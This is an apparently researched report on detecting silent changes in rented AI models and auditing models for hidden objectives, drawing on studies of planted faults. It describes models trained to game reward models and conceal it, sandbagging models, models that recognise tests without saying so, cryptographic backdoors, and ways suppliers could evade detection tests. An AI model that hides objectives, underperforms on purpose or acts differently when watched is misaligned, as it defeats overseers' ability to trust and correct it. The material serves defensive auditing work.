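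A deploying company would have had trouble seeing a fault like this in its own figures. Suppose the insurer's assistant is normally right on 94 percent of claims, and a routing fault lowers that to 84 percent for the 16 percent of claims it affects. Overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points. The insurer handles about 110 claims a day, and chance alone moves a day's accuracy by more than 2 points. Even if the fault stayed at its worst level and staff knew the right decision on every claim, they would need about 1,850 claims, or two and a half weeks' worth, to have a good chance of detecting it.

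OpenAI and Anthropic had full access to the weights, training data and serving software, but neither company prevented its fault. Inspecting Claude's weights would not have helped, because the faults were not in them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not included it in its launch tests. Full access was more useful after people complained, because only the developers could find and fix the causes.

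### A similar incident in 2026

Anthropic had comparable trouble with its programming tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describe three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, to shorten delays. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, making the model forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more.

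The model's weights had not changed, and companies that connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the tool, partly because an unrelated internal experiment made it hard to reproduce. The instruction limiting length had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later ran broader evaluations, one showed a 3 percent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

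Anthropic says users made the repairs possible by sending feedback through the tool or posting reproducible examples online. Neither its accounts nor OpenAI's mention a customer's responsible AI team. Some of the users presumably worked for deploying companies, and a team may have complained privately, but there is no published evidence that such teams catch silent changes.

Suppliers' public notices can also be too vague to act on. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) warned customers of a potential issue with a model on the company's API. Eight minutes after it was posted, the notice did not describe the symptoms or the cause. A customer would have had to run its own tests to decide whether to keep using the model.

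### How a customer can test for a change

A customer can test for a change with black-box access alone. It sends each prompt in a fixed set several times and saves the answers. Later it does the same with the same prompts and compares the two sets of answers. One answer per prompt would not be enough, because answers to the same prompt vary even when the model has not changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this comparison. They measure the agreement between two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. For each prompt, they then calculate

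distance = (average agreement among old answers) + (average agreement among new answers) − 2 × (average agreement between old and new answers).

Suppose two old answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old answer and a new one match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17), or 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool the old and new answers, split them at random and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

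With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a model that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its text). Because of the 5 percent threshold, a team that ran the test every week on an unchanged model would expect two or three false alarms a year.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one supplier's version of one model. The endpoints came from nine companies that were serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Answers from 11 of the endpoints differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published, and some were further from the original than a completely different model's would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed the connection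 and said they had not shared the results with any supplier before publication.

Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could compare each supplier's version with the original. A company that rents a closed model can only compare the model's current answers with ones it saved earlier. If it saved answers in March, it can find out whether the model has changed since then, but not whether the supplier was serving the advertised model in March.

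Newer tests are much cheaper. Some suppliers return the probabilities behind each token, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a one-letter prompt and compare the average probabilities for the first token of the answer over time. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues do without them by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so a model that used to alternate between the two tokens begins to give only one.

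Their test sends five such prompts three times each. If the two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word all three times on about a quarter of prompts, but on all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000.

| Test | What the supplier must return | What the researchers found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights | Less than $1 per audit |
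| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Token probabilities | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months | About $0.14 a year for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | The first word of the output | Changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days | About $0.52 a year for hourly tests of the endpoints studied |

Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The 2026 study covered mostly inexpensive models, so its rate may not apply to the most advanced ones. Its method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word the model produced. A company that bought a finished assistant may be unable to send one-word prompts straight to the model. The insurer would have to resubmit whole claims, with the same policy documents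 each time so that it doesn't mistake its own updates for the supplier's.

### What text alone cannot reveal

Cai and colleagues examined how well such tests work when a supplier is trying to hide a substitution. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its compressed version, and the classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, about as good as guessing. In earlier research, the same method had been about 98 percent accurate at telling different models apart. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. The models they tested could usually name their family but rarely their size or compression, and a supplier can instruct a model to give another name.

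Gao and colleagues' statistical test also did worse in this study. On smaller compressed models, it usually detected the substitution close to 5 percent of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. On larger models, a supplier could weaken the test by using the substitute for only some requests. The supplier could also recognize familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

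A company can make that last trick harder by testing with its own past cases instead of a published benchmark, and by rotating among several sets of them. Evasion matters less if the company is mainly concerned about accidents like Anthropic's, where nobody was trying to fool the customers. The risk is greater with a cheap reseller that saves money on every request it diverts to a smaller model.

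Stronger proof requires help from the supplier or another party. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can certify which model produced an answer, but the supplier has to install it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material and checks the user-visible summaries of a model's reasoning.

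### What to do after an alarm

Detecting a change doesn't show whether the change is harmful. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two endpoints' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed (an R² of 0.39). One of the changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected was probably superficial, because the reported tokens changed while the probabilities behind them stayed the same.

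To find out whether the new version is worse, the company has to rerun cases with known correct decisions, much as a bank repeats its validation tests after launch. It should save each answer as well as the overall score. Suppose the assistant got 344 of the insurer's 400 Spanish test claims right just before the change and 330 just after. Judged only by the overall scores, 86 and 82.5 percent, the drop could easily be due to chance. But if the saved answers show that 20 claims went from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Even this comparison would miss a new rule against a second repair firm if none of the 400 claims mentioned that firm, and it could miss deliberately hidden behaviour for the same reason.

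The alarm doesn't identify the cause either, because new weights, a rewritten prompt and a different chip can all change the answers. The customer has to ask the supplier, who may not say. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked several suppliers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

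The customer can reverse the change only if the supplier still offers the old version. If the customer pins that version, it also keeps the old faults and will have to move when the supplier retires it. It makes sense to test the replacement while both versions are available, by running them on the same cases.

A contract can require notice of planned changes, and the insurer's vendor should have to pass on any notice it receives from the developer. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, but a public promise is weaker than a contract term. Advance notice would not have helped with the Claude faults, because Anthropic didn't know about them. The contract should also require prompt notice when a fault is discovered, with the dates and the affected requests. About 3,400 of the insurer's claims would fall within the period of a fault that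 lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and staff could use a list of affected requests to identify which decisions to reopen.

A second supplier lets a company switch while the first one investigates. BoundaryML (2025), a software vendor, advises companies to roll back first and investigate later, and to try a competitor's model if one developer's model fails. It also warns that features available from only one supplier can make switching prohibitively expensive. The company needs to have already tested the second model on its own cases, with prompts adapted to that model. It should also ask which developer's model each product contains, since one fault could affect two vendors that rent the same model.

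The insurer could also send claims back to its human handlers. If each claim takes 20 minutes without the assistant, 110 claims a day would take about 37 hours, which is a full day's work for five people. The insurer would have to know in advance where to find those people.

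## Auditing a model with a hidden objective, with and without its weights

Rerunning saved cases can show a company that its model has got worse, but it can't reveal a fault the model had from the start unless one of those cases brings it out. To measure how well investigators can find such faults, researchers plant one in a model and give them the model without saying what the fault is. The investigators were mostly AI research specialists or AI agents working in their place. None was a responsible AI team at a deploying company, which would usually have less access and time.

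### Four teams and a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores by exploiting mistakes made by its reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused this model and describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The training began with invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advising anyone to see a doctor. Further training taught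 the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on preferences that the further training never rewarded. This suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the grader, and that a company that found and blocked all 47 habits would still have a faulty model.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The three teams with wider access all identified the objective, one in about 90 minutes, and the fourth failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking unusual responses and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often label.

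The result suggests that access to the weights and the data matters, but only one team worked without it, and that team may also have differed from the others in skill or luck. Because the other three teams had both, the experiment can't show which helped more.

### What the weights added and what the data added

AI agents can attempt the same audit many times because they don't remember the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had developed the agents on this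 audit, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The interpretability tools' success depended partly on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. The tool may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search the training data.

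Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a tool that needs the weights but not the original training data. One modified copy of the model turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In a typical successful run, an agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases in reward models. The descriptions also contained false details, so it was safer to rely on recurring themes. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found, but it helped them connect those behaviors to a common cause.

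The training data could also be enough without the tool. Agents limited to the early training data often searched for "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from later stages and mostly looked there.

The data would probably reveal less in practice than it did in the puzzle, where some documents came close to stating the fault outright. The fraud files behind the insurer's wrongful refusals contain no instruction to distrust a particular repair firm. An investigator would have to count how often each firm appears in them, then test whether the model treats the most frequently named firms differently.

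A team with neither weights nor data can still prove that a model behaves oddly. Suppose the team asks the model for 200 savoury recipes and finds chocolate in 60 of them, while another model includes it in 4. That difference is too large to be chance. But the team can't tell from the recipes whether the developer trained the model on a chocolate maker's website or the model is exploiting a grader. It can look for evidence by testing the model on other topics. Training on a chocolate maker's website would affect only food, whereas a grader's biases might also affect medical advice. If the model also avoids recommending doctors, it is more likely to be exploiting a grader, though this isn't certain.

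A deploying company may not need to know for certain why a model is misbehaving before acting. For example, a health insurer that finds its assistant steering people away from doctors has enough evidence to switch it off.

### Success rates by tool

White-box tools have performed less impressively in later experiments. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into some copies with example conversations and into others with documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

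An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
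| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. Without the helper, the agent often ignored a useful technique or used it badly. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could have continued raw text, it never tried.

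Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. On the easiest group of models, the tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the two groups trained more strongly against disclosure, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some tools gave the agent false leads. For example, the honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

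Chat alone was enough to find behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. On the hardest models, no other tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, but the average success rate was only 22 percent.

One planted behaviour resembles the insurer's problem with the repair firm. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. The agent exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another by having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

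Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box techniques did best. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. Techniques that made the model complete a partly written message let a small auditing model uncover the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of three settings. In one of those two, the secret was whether the user was male or female, so guessing would have been right half the time. In the third setting, where the secret was a word, almost nothing worked well. White-box tools usually helped, but less than the black-box techniques. They had looked much better on the secret word in an earlier draft, before the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data and removed a telltale pattern from the model's internal activity.

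"Black-box" access in these studies often includes more than a customer has. A company that rents a model may be able to set the system prompt, but its supplier may not let it write the start of an answer or send raw text. The insurer, which has a finished assistant, probably can't do any of these things, so it may not reach even the 35.5 percent for ordinary chat.

The insurer can, however, change a claim and see how the model responds. Anthropic's CHIVE project used AI agents to find unexpected behaviour in language models and explain it by editing the prompts. Agents that were also given tools for reading the models' internal activity predicted the effect of an edit no better than agents that only read the transcript.

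Success also depends on the kind of fault the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases, in which an auditing agent identified racial bias most often, gender bias less often and age bias least often. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that tended to put the bias into words. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that an audit that can find racial bias would also have found bias against older patients.

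### False alarms

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A company needs to know that false positive rate before it abandons a product because of an audit.

Two experiments included models without the fault, and their results were very different. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

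Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during evaluation. A second group had 160 hours of working time, equivalent to four people for a week, to identify those two. They could question the models, read transcripts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging.

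The sandbagging models were hard to detect because the first group had trained them to imitate the answers of a weaker model. It also gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off false alarms. The investigators saw real signs of deception in one sandbagging model's internal activity but had trouble deciding whether to trust them.

They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. This time they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than a coin toss would do on average. But training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A company that only wants full performance could train its model on a correct example without working out whether it was sandbagging.

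Taylor and colleagues used only one team of investigators and a handful of models, and the people who built the models were trying to defeat the investigators. A fault that arises by accident may be easier to find.

### Rare faults and triggers

Some faults escape testing simply because they are rare. If each test has a probability *p* of showing the fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is

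1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A company that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a dangerous answer, and it needs about 30,000 tests to raise that chance to 95 percent.

Even when *n* tests turn up no faults, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the insurer couldn't rule out a fault rate of 0.3 percent, or 120 wrong recommendations among its 40,000 claims a year.

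Real use involves far more conversations than testing does. A million conversations would contain about 100 of the dangerous answers, but somebody has to recognize them. Suppose 50 companies share those conversations equally and their staff recognize one dangerous answer in 20. Each company would receive about two dangerous answers, and about 45 companies would notice none. The others would have about five reports in total, which a reporting network such as ECRI's could combine.

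The formula works only if the tests resemble real use, because *p* is the fault's rate in the tests. If a behaviour depends on a trigger that the tests never contain, *p* is zero and no number of tests will reveal it.

The insurer is more likely to find the refusals tied to one repair firm by editing its test claims than by running more of them. If the vendor has disclosed that it used the old fraud files, the team could take ten honest claims and insert the name of each of 500 repair firms in turn, even without seeing the files. Those 5,000 tests would probably expose the firm, whereas a random sample of 5,000 claims probably wouldn't include it even once.

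This works only when someone guesses what kind of trigger to look for, and an attacker can choose one that nobody would guess. Checking all of the roughly 95 quadrillion possible strings of 12 lower-case letters would take about 3,000 years at a million a second. Tests can also mislead because a model recognizes them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

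### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a malicious supplier could hide a backdoor from any feasible black-box test. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept aside and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

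Their result concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Suppose a tester can send as many inputs as they like to both the original model and the backdoored version. Without the key, no method whose computing time stays manageable as the problem grows will find even one input on which the two give different answers. The backdoored model therefore passes every accuracy test that the original would pass.

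The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently forge a digital signature, the kind of code that lets a computer check who issued a software update. Most computer security already depends on that assumption. The proof also assumes that the supplier is deliberately cheating. It doesn't show that any supplier has done this, and an accidental fault like the insurer's is very unlikely to be hidden this well.

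Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in two relatively simple types of model, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. Neither type is a large language model, so backdoors in language models may be easier to find.

A company could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but Goldwasser and colleagues identify limits to each method they consider. The supplier could prove mathematically that it trained the model honestly, but this requires much more computing and suits a customer renting computers better than one paying for expertise. The company could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to each input, which works only if the company knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

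Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can use the same process to reconstruct the rule for recognizing it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

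The proof doesn't cover the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because those don't depend on labels. It also assumes the defender already has some inputs that trigger the backdoor and some that don't. An insurer that has never noticed a wrong refusal has no such collection. It could start building one after a successful appeal, and reconstruction would then help it find what else triggers the same behaviour.

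### Arguments for and against wider access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because the results depend on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows those questions can train the model to answer them acceptably without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box tests also offer little guidance on how to fix the problems they find.

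Internal evidence can also support stronger reassurance. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many examples and report that the answers looked even-handed. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether classifiers can predict from the model's internal activity if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can predict this, the model is unlikely to be using that information. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, partly because these help auditors choose better tests. The insurer's 5,000 tests with firm names are a small example.

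Black-box tools did better than white-box ones in AuditBench, but that isn't a reason to deny auditors the weights, because an auditor who has them can use both kinds of tool. The scores are a reason not to expect much from today's white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to faults that developed gradually during ordinary training.

Cen and Alur ask when auditors need more than black-box access, which carries fewer risks and allows the same tests on any kind of model. Stronger access would add little for the insurer's Spanish claims until the team had measured the gap, but it could matter a great deal for a suspected backdoor.

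A more practical objection is that most deploying companies couldn't use the weights if they had them. Many responsible AI teams have trouble interpreting an accuracy figure, and even the agents in AuditBench often misread good evidence. In one case, a tool pointed to features of programming test cases, which were directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions.

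The investigators in the sandbagging experiment also spent 240 hours on five models and still got most of them wrong. If 200 customers of one product each spent that long auditing it, the total would be 48,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work for one person, and they would largely be repeating each other's work.

Developers also worry that each customer with a copy of the weights makes a leak more likely, and that a leak could help competitors or people who want to misuse the model. Another reason for their reluctance, according to Casper and colleagues, is that a thorough audit could reveal weaknesses that damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits.

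Limiting access to a few trusted outside auditors would address much of the security concern. Casper and colleagues describe ways to do this while keeping the weights under the developer's control. Auditors could run their analyses remotely through an interface that doesn't allow copying, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could work much as they do in financial auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, which also hold sensitive information.

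An outside audit wouldn't replace the insurer's own tests, because the auditor wouldn't have the insurer's claims or know its policy limits. The auditor could also examine the wrong model. The fault behind the refusals came from the vendor's fine-tuning, so an audit of the developer's original model wouldn't find it. The insurer should ask which version the auditor examined, when, and with what access, because it can't judge the audit without knowing what the auditor was able to see. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives people false confidence.

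The buyer could also ask how well the auditor's methods work on planted faults. An auditor who reported finding 6 of 20 planted faults and wrongly flagging 1 of 20 sound models would give the buyer more useful information than one who reported only that they found no problems.

### What a company gains by running an open-weight model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to ask anyone for access. The most immediate benefit may be control over the text that goes into the model. The company can write the start of an answer, have the model produce the user's messages, or send it raw text. These techniques worked best in AuditBench, and none requires interpreting the model's internal activity.

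The company can also train the model further, which the investigators in the sandbagging experiment could do only in the second phase. For popular open models, it can use interpretability tools that other people have already built, such as the ones Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released. Training a new tool is expensive but affordable. The main stage for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A specialist who can run the tool and recognize its false statements would cost far more.

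A company that runs the model itself still doesn't get the training data, and it takes on security checks that a supplier might otherwise have done. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of these models in more than 5,000 public code repositories. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, they found no step that verified where a model came from. The flags cover dangers such as files that can run malicious code when loaded, so they provide little information about hidden objectives. But developers who skip a check that software can do automatically are unlikely to spend a week looking for a hidden objective.

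Open weights would help the insurer most if its vendor had fine-tuned a public model and agreed to hand over the fine-tuned weights. The insurer could run the same claims through the vendor's version and the public original. If only the vendor's version refused claims that named the repair firm, the fine-tuning almost certainly caused the fault. White-box tools might also do better here than their average in AuditBench suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, which may make their planted faults unusually easy to find. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand fraud files may leave the same kind of trace.
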